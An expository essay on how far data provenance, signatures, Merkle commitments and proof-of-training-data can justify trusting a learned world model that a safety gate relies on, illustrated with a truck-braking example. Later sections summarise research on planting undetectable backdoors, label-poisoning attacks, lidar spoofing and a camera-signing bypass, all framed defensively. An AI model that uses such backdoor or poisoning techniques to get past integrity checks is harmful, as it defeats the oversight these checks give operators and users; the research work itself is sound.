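# Training-data provenance and integrity as grounds for trusting a learned environment model

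## Learned environment models and the case for checking their data

An environment model, also called a world model or dynamics model, is a function that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an action. Engineers have long written such functions by hand, starting from physics. A learned environment model is instead trained on records of what happened when people or machines acted. Some designs for safe AI agents allow an action only if a checker can use the model to show that the consequences are acceptable. A wrong model can make that check worthless, so anyone who relies on it needs a reason to trust the model. One proposed reason is that the data's owners documented where it came from, protected it from alteration and tied it to the finished model. It is harder to determine how much trust this history justifies, especially in conditions the data never covered,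 than to determine whether the records are clean.

### Fitting a model to recorded transitions

Mathematically, the model is a conditional probability distribution, $P(s' \mid s, a)$. For a world in state $s$ and an agent that takes action $a$, it gives the probability of each possible next state $s'$. The training data are recorded transitions, triples $(s, a, s')$ that hold the state before, the action, and the state after. A learning method starts from a large family of candidate functions, indexed by adjustable numbers $\theta$ (in a neural network, the weights). In a common recipe it then looks for the weights that make the recorded outcomes most probable, which means maximising

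$$\sum_i \log P_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i)$$

over all the recorded transitions. The sum has no term for a transition that nobody recorded. There the prediction depends on the method's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some functions over others that fit the data equally well.

As a running example, a haulage firm trains a model of stopping distance on logs from its own trucks. Every log carries a valid digital signature, and every logged stop took place on dry road. For a truck braking at the limit of its tyres on level ground, ignoring brake lag, the stopping distance is $d = v^2 / (2 \mu g)$, where $v$ is the speed, $\mu$ the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) with a friction coefficient of 0.7, this is about 14 m, which matches the model's prediction. When the control software has to determine whether the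 truck can stop within a 30 m gap, the checker compares the predicted 14 m with the 30 m available and approves. This is correct on dry road, where the truck stops with about 16 m to spare.

Friction never varies in these logs, though, so a model that has learned $d = 0.073\,v^2$, with no friction term, fits them as well as one that has learned the full formula.

The behaviour policy is whoever or whatever chose the recorded actions, which means human drivers in the truck's case and an earlier controller in others. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a learned model used as a driving simulator is reliable only on the pairs of observation and action that the behaviour policy exercised. A new controller picks its own actions, so it queries the model on other pairs. Coverage is the set of states and actions that the training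 data samples well enough to support an error estimate. This set can be smaller than it looks. For example, truck drivers seldom brake as hard as they can, so even dry-road logs may contain few examples of the emergency stop that the checker most needs to predict.

Fidelity is how closely the model's predictions match what the world does, and *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) identifies the gap between model and true environment as what limits learned world models. Oefinger and colleagues used 400 clips to test two open driving models, Vista and Epona, which generate video of the road ahead for a commanded manoeuvre. Vista's video was closer to real footage, scoring 151.3 against Epona's 159.4 on Fréchet Video Distance, a standard measure on which lower is better. But according to a separate recognition model, Vista's videos showed the commanded manoeuvre only 33%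 of the time, against 54% for Epona and 12.5% for chance. Vista's paths also strayed from the command by an average of 4.56 m, compared with 2.35 m for Epona's. Both models followed commands to start from rest or come to a stop poorly. Two models are a small sample, and the researchers call the exercise illustrative, but it shows that realistic video can be a poor guide to whether a model responds correctly to actions, which is what anyone approving a braking manoeuvre depends on.

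### The proposer and the gate

The idea of an agent that acts only on proof has its own literature, much of it from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent with an intelligent but "not fully trusted" component, the suggester. Given an observation $o$, the suggester returns an action $a$ together with a formal proof of

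$$EU(o, a) \ge EU(o, \pi_{fb}(o)).$$

Here $EU$ is expected utility and $\pi_{fb}$ is a fallback policy, a default such as doing nothing. The agent checks the proof and takes action $a$ if the proof is valid. If the proof fails or the suggester returns an error, the agent takes the fallback action. Nobody has to trust the suggester, because a suggestion without a valid proof has no effect on what the agent does. The agent does at least as well as its fallback, provided that the proof system proves only true statements.

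Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, uses the plainer names "proposer" and "gate" for the same division of labour. The proposer, which can be a person, a language model or a search procedure, suggests actions and is untrusted. The gate, ideally small and mechanical, checks them. For an agent in the physical world, the gate allows an action only if the environment model shows that it is acceptable. Amin traces the pattern to LCF, a theorem-proving system from the early 1970s in which an untrusted front end produced evidence and a small trusted core validated it.

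Amin's own demonstration is a programming-language interpreter that can change its rules while it runs. Its gate admits a change under which applying the number 2 to 3 and 4 multiplies all three to give 24, because a machine-checked proof shows that ordinary sums such as 1 + 2 keep their results. It refuses a change that would double every numeric result, since no such proof exists. Unlike the truck's gate, this one needs no model of the outside world, because its proof is only about code.

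The original motive at MIRI was self-improvement. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares use the title phrase for an agent's reasoning about more intelligent future versions of itself. An agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart, so it has to reason about the successor abstractly. A proof about source code can do this without listing every action in advance. *New report* (2015), MIRI's announcement of that paper, includes the caveat that real agents are unlikely to rest their behaviour entirely on proofs, which were only the best formal model available. Logic itself also limits the approach in the 2014 paper. By theorems of Gödel and Löb, a gate that uses a standard proof system cannot establish that a successor relying on the same system will prove only truths, so it cannot approve even some obviously safe rewrites. A better environment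 model would not remove that obstacle. The weakness relevant to the truck is different and would remain even if the logic were perfect.

### Why a proof about an action is a proof about the model

In the 2014 design, the function $EU$ contains, as Fallenstein and Soares put it, "essentially all of our agent's model of the environment". For a learned model the dependence is easy to write out. Take a utility $U(s')$ between 0 and 1, and let the agent observe the state directly:

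$$EU(s, a) = \sum_{s'} P_\theta(s' \mid s, a)\, U(s').$$

The true expected utility has the same form, with the world's own distribution $P^*$ in place of $P_\theta$. Let $\varepsilon_a$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event after action $a$. The true value then lies within $\varepsilon_a$ of the modelled one. Now suppose that the gate holds a valid proof that $a$ beats the fallback by a margin $m$. It follows that $a$ is at least as good in reality when

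$$m \ge \varepsilon_a + \varepsilon_{fb},$$

where $\varepsilon_{fb}$ is the model's error about the fallback action. The proof fixes $m$. It contains nothing about either error, and the 2014 design accepts an action even when $m$ is zero. The truck's gate is in the same position: its proof that 14 is less than 30 is beyond dispute, and the 14 came from the model.

A subtler problem is that logs don't directly record the quantity the gate needs. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) writes the quantity in the theorem as $E[U \mid O = o, do(A := a)]$, the expected utility if the agent intervenes to set its action to $a$. Logs record what followed when the behaviour policy happened to choose $a$. If drivers braked hard only where the road gripped well, logs from mixed weather would overstate what hard braking achieves, unless they also recorded the grip. Soares at first requires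 the agent to prove that its action will certainly install the intended successor, then relaxes this because cosmic rays, unexpected failures or other agents may interfere. The revised proof includes a probability of failure, which is a fact about the environment that cannot be derived by logic.

Fallenstein and Soares conceded at the outset that formal logic, though suited to source code, is not a good tool for reasoning about the physical environment. In *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) likewise write that formal verification offers a 100% guarantee only "given specified assumptions". They judge that current methods cannot give strong assurances about frontier AI systems, and that verifiable models of how such systems affect their environment remain hard to build.

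### World models in Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea of a gate to AI systems in general. Its framework has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides an auditable guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof, a bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges on such a bound with more computation. The framework also requires the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of allowing too many outcomes. For the truck, the world model is the model of stopping distance, the specification is the rule that the truck must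 stop within the gap, and the verifier is the comparison of 14 with 30.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building a world model by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. The truck examples below do not come from their paper.

| Level | World model | For the truck |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the implementation | A network that turns camera images straight into brake commands |
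| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A network that predicts stopping distance from speed and braking |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough credence to human-made models | A learner that proposes braking equations and ought to rank the textbook one highly |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | Braking equations that vehicle engineers have gone through line by line |
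| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | Braking equations with a proof that ties them to basic physics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | A rule such as never commanding brake and throttle together |

A neural network trained on the truck logs is at Level 1, one step above having no world model. A model moves up the scale based on its form and the checks it has passed. Training data appears only in the definition of Level 0, as somewhere assumptions are left unstated. By these definitions, signing every log would not raise a black-box model's level.

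The framework's main objection to models learned from data is that many machine-learning methods are prone to being "confidently incorrect" in novel situations. In theory, Bayesian induction solves this by keeping a probability distribution $P(T \mid D)$ over theories $T$ given the data $D$, so the learner is uncertain wherever the surviving theories make different predictions. Exact Bayesian induction is usually intractable, but Dalrymple and colleagues hope that approximations will be good enough. They place a successful approximation at Level 2, or at Level 4 if the model passes further checks. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) outlines a gate based on this principle that blocks an action when the estimated probability of harm is too high. The learner's uncertainty still depends on which theories it starts with. A theory with a friction term and a theory without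 one fit dry-road logs equally well, so the learner will be uncertain about slippery roads only if somebody included both theories at the start.

This is also why Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to represent its domain of applicability, the conditions under which its assumptions hold. Those assumptions may hold only part of the time, and a guarantee that depends on them doesn't apply when they fail. According to one of their footnotes, if the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step, then a policy that is provably safe over $n$ steps in the model should be safe in reality with probability at least $(1 - \varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 100 steps, that is about 90%. Small errors that compound from step to step are a further problem. It is hard to find an $\varepsilon$ that is valid for the road the truck is actually on. In their self-driving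 example, monitors check during operation whether the assumptions still hold and, if not, trigger a backup action, since nobody can safely switch off the controller of a moving car. Monitoring is simplest when designers have written the domain down. For a learned model, as Oefinger and colleagues observe, the boundary is statistical and lies wherever the training conditions ended.

One objection to the programme is that the world is too complex for any adequate model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, which people can at least challenge when the model is explicit. This reply is fair for a model that people can read, but a Level 1 network leaves very little open to challenge. An inspector who cannot read its weights will naturally turn to its training data.

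### Five claims about trustworthy data

Provenance is the record of where data came from, how it was collected and what was done to it afterwards. Data has integrity if nobody has altered it since a stated moment. An attestation is a signed statement about data or a computation that another party can check. In a poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters training data to make the resulting model err in ways the attacker chooses. Tampering means altering data or weights after they were recorded, whether or not the source was honest. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of threats to robots and other physical systems, lists false predictions of safety among its priorities for defence and warns that generative world models can become persistent sources of poisoning. It calls for logs of predicted futures, blocked actions and model updates. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise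 want hardware, from the sensors up, that is guaranteed to reveal tampering.

"The data can be trusted" nevertheless runs together several claims. In the order of the chain from sensor to approved action, they are:

1. The record matches the world. The truck really was travelling at 50 km/h and really stopped in 14 m.
2. Nobody has altered the record since.
3. This data, and no other, produced the weights that the gate relies on.
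4. The model is accurate where the data is dense: dry road, ordinary speeds, ordinary braking.
5. The model is accurate elsewhere.

The claims that a log is correct, that it is unaltered, that a model was trained on it and that the model is accurate can each be true while another is false. If a faulty sensor reads 50 km/h when the truck is doing 55, a 17 m stop from 55 km/h is logged as a 17 m stop from 50, and a valid signature on the log doesn't correct the error. A firm can also keep accurate logs securely and train its model on other data. A model can be accurate even if the source of its data is unknown. The textbook formula would still give the correct stopping distance of 14 m from 50 km/h with a friction value from an anonymous spreadsheet, if that value happened to be right. Good records rule out particular ways a model can go wrong, and their value depends on how likely those failures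 were.

Engineers can check the model's accuracy on dry road by making new stops and comparing the results with its predictions. They have no such simple test for other conditions, because nobody has measurements there. *Reduced-Order Models* (2026) reports that classical linear reduced-order models (simplified physics simulations) came as standard with a certificate, issued in advance for each query, of how far the prediction is valid, but that there is no accepted way yet to provide one for a neural dynamics model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for learned models that can be formally analyzed as well as make predictions. It cites early results on measuring the error of a learned abstraction, but presents the proposal as a vision.

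A model can face queries outside the region its data covers even without a freak event. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) examines game models that language models write as code. Developers accept such a model once it predicts a set of random games with 100% accuracy, but a competent planner concentrates its search on deep and rare positions, and the model can pass the test while being wrong about exactly those. Similarly, the truck's gate could leave the covered region well before the truck meets ice, if a proposer searches for the tightest gap the gate will approve and so sends it queries that no human driver ever produced.

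## Recording and signing data from the sensor onwards

Cryptography can show with very little doubt that nobody has altered a record since a stated moment, which is one of the five claims. How useful this is depends on how early that moment comes. If the haulage firm signs its braking logs once a year, anyone with access to the server could edit them before the firm signs them. Engineers therefore try to sign data as close to the sensor as they can, and to keep an unbroken trail from there to the start of training.

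### From the sensor to a signed record

When a truck brakes from 50 km/h and stops in 14 m, its sensors send their readings to a logging unit. The unit writes a record and computes the record's hash, a short, fixed-length string that a public function derives from the record's bytes. A common function, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so if someone changes the 14 to 13, the old hash will no longer match the record.

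An attacker who can replace the record could also replace the hash, so the unit signs the hash with a private key, a secret number that ideally never leaves a tamper-resistant chip. Only the private key can produce the signature, which anyone with the matching public key can check. A certificate from a recognised authority ties the public key to the unit. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for signing media files and maintains a list of authorities that every validator must recognise.

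The unit's clock may be wrong, and a thief who extracts the key can sign records with any date. A trusted timestamp limits the damage. An outside service receives the record's hash, adds the time and signs both, without seeing the record itself. The timestamp shows that the record existed by then, though the braking could have happened much earlier. C2PA's rules also let an issuer revoke signatures by timestamp, so logs timestamped in May can still be trusted if the key is stolen in June.

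Valid signatures on individual records don't show whether other records are missing. The firm could delete the record of every stop that took too long, and the remaining signatures would still be valid. If each record contains the hash of the one before, a deletion breaks the chain. But a missing stop won't appear as a break in the chain if the driver unplugged the unit beforehand, because it was never recorded.

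### Catching one changed record

A training set may hold millions of records, and whoever trains the model needs a single value that commits to all of them. The root of a Merkle tree is such a value. To build the tree, one hashes each record to make a leaf, hashes the leaves together in pairs, and repeats the pairing on the results until only one hash, the root, remains.

Four logged stops are enough to show how this works. In place of SHA-256, take a toy function that is easy to compute by hand and useless for security:

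$$H(x, y) = (31x + 17y) \bmod 997.$$

For a leaf, $x$ is the speed in km/h and $y$ is the stopping distance in metres. For a node higher in the tree, $x$ and $y$ are the hashes of the two nodes directly below it. Suppose someone changes the third recorded stopping distance from 20 m to 17 m after the firm has signed the root, to make the brakes look better.

| Node | Hash when signed | Hash after the change |
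|---|---|---|
| A: 50 km/h, 14 m | 791 | 791 |
| B: 40 km/h, 9 m | 396 | 396 |
| C: 60 km/h, 20 m (then 17 m) | 206 | 155 |
| D: 30 km/h, 5 m | 18 | 18 |
| A and B together | 346 | 346 |
| C and D together | 710 | 126 |
| Root | 862 | 904 |

The recomputed root, 904, differs from the signed 862, so the check fails. An engineer can trace the mismatch to record C by comparing the tree with a stored copy from the top down, without comparing every record. The tree also allows short proofs of membership. To show that C was in the original set, the firm supplies C and two hashes, 18 and 346, from which anyone can recompute 862. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) explains that, in general, a proof for a set of $n$ records needs $\log_2 n$ such hashes. For about a million records, that is only 20 SHA-256 hashes, or 640 bytes.

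The root must be stored where the attacker can't change it, because anyone who can edit both the data and the stored root can compute a new one. *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2026) proposes signing the root and publishing it to an append-only log. The preprint, by a partner at the investment firm Hack VC, concerns a classifier that recognises vehicles by their sound. Each leaf covers a clip's identifier, its label and the hashes of the audio and the processed features. The training program recomputes the root before it loads any data and aborts if the result differs from the published root.

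Including the label matters because changing a few labels can badly damage a classifier. Dahme relabelled 48 trucks as cars in a set of about 9,600 clips, and the classifier trained on it mistook 95.7% of the test trucks for cars. Its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6% because trucks were rare in the data. A Merkle tree would reveal the relabelling if it happened after the commitment. But Dahme's list of possible attackers includes a compromised annotation vendor, who could change the labels before anyone builds the tree, and the root would still be valid.

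### Logged changes and the check before training

Before training, engineers usually drop corrupt files from the raw logs, resample signals, convert units and split the result into training and test sets. Every step produces new files with new hashes, which the sensor's signature doesn't cover. To trace the training data back to the signed logs, the pipeline has to record the hashes of each step's input and output, along with the code and settings used.

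The log itself needs protection, since an operator could rewrite it after training. FG-Trac, the system in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026), collects log entries into a Merkle tree and puts the root on a blockchain. The root stays the same size as the log grows, but storage for the entries grows with every recorded event. This protects entries once they are in the tree, even if they were false when the pipeline wrote them. If a step always gives the same output for the same input, an auditor can also rerun it and compare hashes.

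The last step before training is an admission check. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) describes one for the components of language models, including datasets. Suppliers sign claims about an artifact's data, code and build environment, and each claim contains the artifact's hash, so nobody can attach it to a different file. The check allows, quarantines or blocks the artifact and records why. In the paper's example, a team downloads a model that has no signing identity and is in a format that can run hidden code when loaded. The check quarantines the model and lists what is missing.

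A strict version for the truck logs would refuse a dataset unless:

1. every file matches the hash in its manifest, the signed list of contents;
2. every device signature is valid, under a certificate that was in force at the time of the timestamp;
3. the recomputed Merkle root equals the signed one;
4. every logged step starts from the output of the step before;
5. the required statements, such as a sensor calibration report, carry a signature from someone entitled to make them.

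A program can carry out the first four checks without trusting anyone's claims about the road or the sensors. The fifth shows only that somebody signed a calibration report. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* is a position paper, and Tan and colleagues have not yet measured how much their strict check slows a pipeline or how often it stops harmless artifacts. They also don't assume that signed provenance will usually be available.

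### What documentation formats record

Datasheets and signed manifests supply the statements that a provenance check looks for. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2021, by analogy with the sheets that accompany electronic components. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes what a datasheet contains and recommends that registries reject any training dataset without one. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends signed manifests from photographs to datasets and models. Most dataset formats have no room for an embedded manifest, so it can go in a separate file alongside the data.

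The third kind is the machine-learning bill of materials, an inventory modelled on the parts lists that software suppliers provide. CycloneDX is a common format for these, and Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) made CycloneDX 1.7 a formal standard. An example in CycloneDX's *ai models and model cards* lists a speech model's training data and the older phoneme model its developers built it from.

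| Format | What it records | What a program can check | What rests on the declarer's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Purpose, composition, collection, preprocessing, labelling, intended uses, distribution, maintenance | Whether each section has an entry | Everything in the entries |
| C2PA manifest | Location and hash of each file, source files, division into training and test sets, signer, time | Hashes, signature, timestamp | How someone collected the data, and whether the list of sources is complete |
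| Machine-learning bill of materials | Datasets, parent models, architecture, licences, performance figures | Structure, and hashes where the author included them | Whether the developer really trained on the listed data |

A signature on a declaration shows who signed it and that its wording hasn't changed since, but not whether it is true. The example manifest in C2PA's guidance, for instance, wrongly gives the format of a model's binary parameter file as XML text, and a signature over that manifest would still verify. The guidance also suggests that statistical analysis of the training, test and evaluation sets can prove that they represent each other and the real world. The first claim is reasonable, but comparing the sets with each other can't establish the second. If the haulage firm randomly splits logs recorded only on dry roads, the resulting sets will closely resemble each other,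 and comparing them can't reveal that wet roads are missing.

### Valid signatures on false records

A signature proves only that a device's key signed certain bytes, which can be far from proving what the device's sensor captured. In September 2025 the photographer Adam Horshack found that a Nikon Z6 III camera would take an image file from another camera, combine it with a black frame in its multiple-exposure mode and sign the result as its own. He did this without breaking the encryption, according to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*. He later obtained a valid signature for an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported that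 Nikon suspended its authentication service and said it would revoke every certificate it had issued. A truck's logging unit with a similar flaw would sign any braking record that someone copied onto its memory.

Better software could close that hole, but it could not help when the false signal comes from outside the device. A lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of its own laser pulses, and an attacker can aim another laser at it to overwrite its measurements. In *SLAMSpoof* (2025), researchers did this to ground vehicles that worked out their position by matching lidar scans to a map. The attack caused position errors of more than 4.2 m, wider than a typical lane, in all three of the popular localization algorithms they tested. It often failed where the surroundings had many distinctive features. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) raised the success rate in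 city streets and indoors by making the injected shapes move over time.

These were demonstrations by researchers, but in a vehicle logging training data, every scan would have received a valid signature, because the lidar really did receive that light. A constant position error wouldn't affect the truck's measured stopping distance, which is the difference between two positions. But a 4.2 m error that appeared halfway through a 14 m stop could make the recorded distance anything from about 10 to 18 m.

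An attacker may not need a laser to mislead a lidar. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) does it with mirrors, so that the sensor correctly measures a scene that someone has arranged. The paper suggests telling mirrors from ordinary surfaces by the strength and shape of the returning pulse, but this defence is still a concept and needs training data that nobody has yet collected at scale. Staging can also be as simple as recording braking trials on a freshly cleaned track with new tyres. Every reading is then correct, but the firm's logs misrepresent its fleet.

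### What a second sensor adds

A second sensor provides evidence about the event itself, whereas a signature covers only what happened to the record after capture. Suppose the truck whose faulty speed sensor logs 55 km/h as 50 also has an accelerometer. It measures a deceleration of about 6.9 m/s² for 2.2 s, which means the truck slowed by about 15.2 m/s, or 55 km/h. The two readings conflict, so the firm knows one of the sensors is wrong.

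Nagata and colleagues use the same principle against lidar spoofing. Their defence compares the position estimated from lidar with inertial dead reckoning, which tracks a vehicle by adding up its measured accelerations and turns. An external laser doesn't affect those measurements. They report that the method detects spoofing accurately, including their own improved attack, and reduces the resulting drift. But dead reckoning also accumulates errors, so a false position that moved slowly enough might pass for ordinary drift. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on lidar, notes that spoofing usually targets one vehicle at a time, so data from unaffected vehicles nearby can expose it.

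Agreement between two sensors is weaker evidence if both could be wrong for the same reason. If each sensor fails in one out of a thousand stops, and the failures are independent, both fail together in one out of a million. If both depend on the same faulty clock, they can fail together as often as the clock does. Two sensors that record the same staged braking trial will also agree, even though the trial was staged. Signing each sensor's data with a separate key still prevents anyone from later editing one stream to match the other.

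### Labels, simulations and generated trajectories

Much of the data that trains environment models never came from a sensor. People or models write labels, simulators produce trajectories, and one learned model may generate training examples for another. A signature on such data shows who released it, but the data's accuracy depends on the system that made it. Its provenance therefore has to include that system's version, inputs and settings and, if the system was itself a learned model, its training data. For this purpose, C2PA gives a generative model's output the source type "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" and has a corresponding label for output other than media.

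A user can use the label to decide what to audit. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) used a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B-Instruct, to annotate driving videos with descriptions, hypothetical events and suitable driving decisions. Human annotators checked 100 random samples and found major errors or hallucinations in 14, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 22%. The study's main results pointed the same way on the 86 good samples, which is reassuring for its conclusions. But someone who trained an environment model on the full set would still be using data that is badly wrong about one time in seven, even if the record of its origin were complete.

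With simulator output, the problem is often an unrecorded setting. For example, a driving simulator could show rain but compute every stop with a dry-road friction coefficient of 0.7, so its files would pair the label "wet" with dry-road stopping distances. In *Replicable Simulation-Based Robot Validation through Provenance*, Ortega, Wiest and colleagues (2026) built a system that automatically records provenance for a small mobile robot navigating simulated rooms. It links each result to the floor plan, scenario, configuration and tools that produced it, using PROV-O, a standard vocabulary for provenance. They found that some settings exist only as defaults inside the software, and that on real robots some information may be available only at start-up. They knew of no earlier study that had modelled provenance for robotics data.

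### How well public datasets are documented

The largest recent counts come from Hugging Face, the main public repository for models and datasets, and they show that little of this information reaches most users. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated a bill of materials for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54.31 out of 100. Only 39.35% named any dataset, and none had an entry for information about training. The missing training entries probably reflect the extraction tool as well as the publishers, because several fields were empty in every record.

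Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, traced the links between models and datasets. Starting from 152,246 models that users had liked, along with those models' ancestors, they could connect 39,942, about 26%, to an identifiable dataset. Nearly a fifth of the dataset names they found could not be matched to a dataset. Among datasets labelled with a permissive licence, 96.5% lacked the licence text to support the label. Licences have no bearing on accuracy, but they are among the easiest facts to document, so this gap suggests that harder facts may also be poorly documented. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) found that 12.9% of 554,300 datasets stated their intended task in their descriptive fields.

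Popular datasets are often poorly documented too. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025; first appeared in 2023) checked the documentation of 100 popular datasets against a list based on datasheets. Very few were more than half complete. About half described how the data was collected, 19% gave the period of collection, and 2% mentioned uses to avoid. For an environment model, a warning about untested road conditions would belong under uses to avoid.

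A full datasheet can still leave a weak part of the data undetected. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) examined XTREMESPEECH, a four-country text collection with exemplary documentation. The documentation described the collection as a whole, but in the Kenyan portion the agreement statistic $\kappa$, which is 1 for perfect agreement between annotators and 0 for chance, was only 0.13. Similarly, a datasheet for the truck logs could report a low average sensor error while one depot's trucks were badly out of calibration.

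Robot data has similar gaps. *Curate, Connect, Inquire* (2025), on datasets of people working with robots, notes that institutional repositories have no peer review, so statements about calibration and annotation quality depend on the researchers and curators. *RoboJev* (2026), which presents a model that judges whether a robot has completed its task, gives a SHA-256 hash for every video frame in its figures. But it acknowledges that the full chain of licences for the training data is undocumented and that the availability of some sources has changed.

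Well-known driving datasets do better. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm rated the published evidence for several of them against the dataset properties in ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles. They found explicit evidence of integrity, traceability, and calibrated and synchronised sensors for KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset. For label accuracy, completeness and representativeness, they found only partial evidence in all three, with no measured rates of labelling error and no explicit targets for which driving conditions the data should cover.

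## Proving which data produced the weights

The haulage firm can hold signed logs, a published Merkle root and a full datasheet, and still end up with a model trained on different data. Suppose it hires a contractor whose program checks the logs against the root before training, and the contractor then returns a file of weights. The root identifies the logs and a hash of the file identifies the weights, but neither proves that training on those logs produced those weights. The contractor could have mixed in records from another fleet, skipped half the logs to save money, or edited the weights after training.

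*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) uses the term computational integrity for the missing assurance that an output came from running a stated program on a stated input. Here the program is the training code, the input is the logs and the output is the weights.

Repeating the training and comparing the resulting weights is the obvious check, but *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) explains why it is rarely practical. Hardware arithmetic varies slightly, so two runs seldom end with exactly the same weights, and a government that repeated every run would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence that costs less than a second training run.

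### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Testing the finished model can't fully replace such evidence, because tests can miss a backdoor, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change a model's output by altering the input very slightly. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The bank tests it on applications it had held back, and the accuracy is as promised. But the company can sell customers a service that changes a few insignificant digits of the loan amount so that the classifier always approves the loan. Similarly, a model that predicts whether the truck will stop within a gap could have a backdoor triggered by the last decimal places of the recorded speed.

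One construction by Goldwasser and colleagues uses digital signatures to add a backdoor to any classifier. Someone who can query the model but lacks the key cannot feasibly find any input on which it differs from the original. That guarantee doesn't cover people who can inspect the weights. A second construction hides the backdoor from them too, but only in particular kinds of simple network, such as random ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers fed in at the start. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, even given the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a trainer could do the same with other popular training methods.

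A proof that the contractor ran the right algorithm on the right data would therefore rule out a backdoor only if it also covered the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier could supply these numbers, the trainer could prove it drew them fairly, or several servers could generate them jointly, in which case only one server needs to be honest.

Attackers who can only tamper with training labels are in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that planting a backdoor this way amounts to teaching the model a rule from examples. A defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used can learn the rule by running the same procedure. Getting those examples may be hard, which Kaneko treats as a separate problem. The backdoors that keep their cryptographic protection are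 planted through the training randomness or direct changes to the weights, and signing the dataset doesn't protect against either method.

### Replaying saved checkpoints

Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning in 2021 as a way to settle who owns a model. The trainer gives the verifier the training data, the order in which it was used, the training settings, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers routinely save at intervals during training. The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints, retrains from the earlier one on the data listed for that segment, and compares the result with the later one. Hardware noise rules out an exact match, so the verifier accepts an error that is small compared with how far the weights moved between the two checkpoints. If they moved 10 units and the rerun ends 0.1 units from the later checkpoint, the error is 1%.

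Other researchers soon found ways to cheat. A trainer could report the first half of one run and the second half of another, hiding the data used in the first half of the second run. It could also choose supposedly random starting weights that were close to the final ones, or craft data that pushed the weights in a chosen direction.

Choi and colleagues set a stricter goal, proof-of-training-data, which has to withstand any computationally feasible cheat, not just those that take less compute than honest training. In their scheme, the random seed that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data must come from a hash of the dataset. Changing one bit of the dataset produces a completely different order, so the trainer can't work backwards from finished weights to an innocent-looking dataset. This also removes most of the trainer's freedom to rig the starting weights.

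Their other tool is a memorisation test. For a record $d$ and weights $W$, they define

$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \text{average loss on unseen records} - \text{loss on } d,$$

where loss measures prediction error. Language models predict text slightly better just after training on it, and $\mathcal{M}$ tends to peak at the next checkpoint. The verifier samples 1% of the data and looks for peaks where the reported order puts them. In experiments on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, this exposed spliced runs and checkpoints that the trainer had made up by averaging others. It also gave a fairly tight upper limit on how much of the declared data the trainer had skipped. The new tests cost only 1.3% as much computing as the training run.

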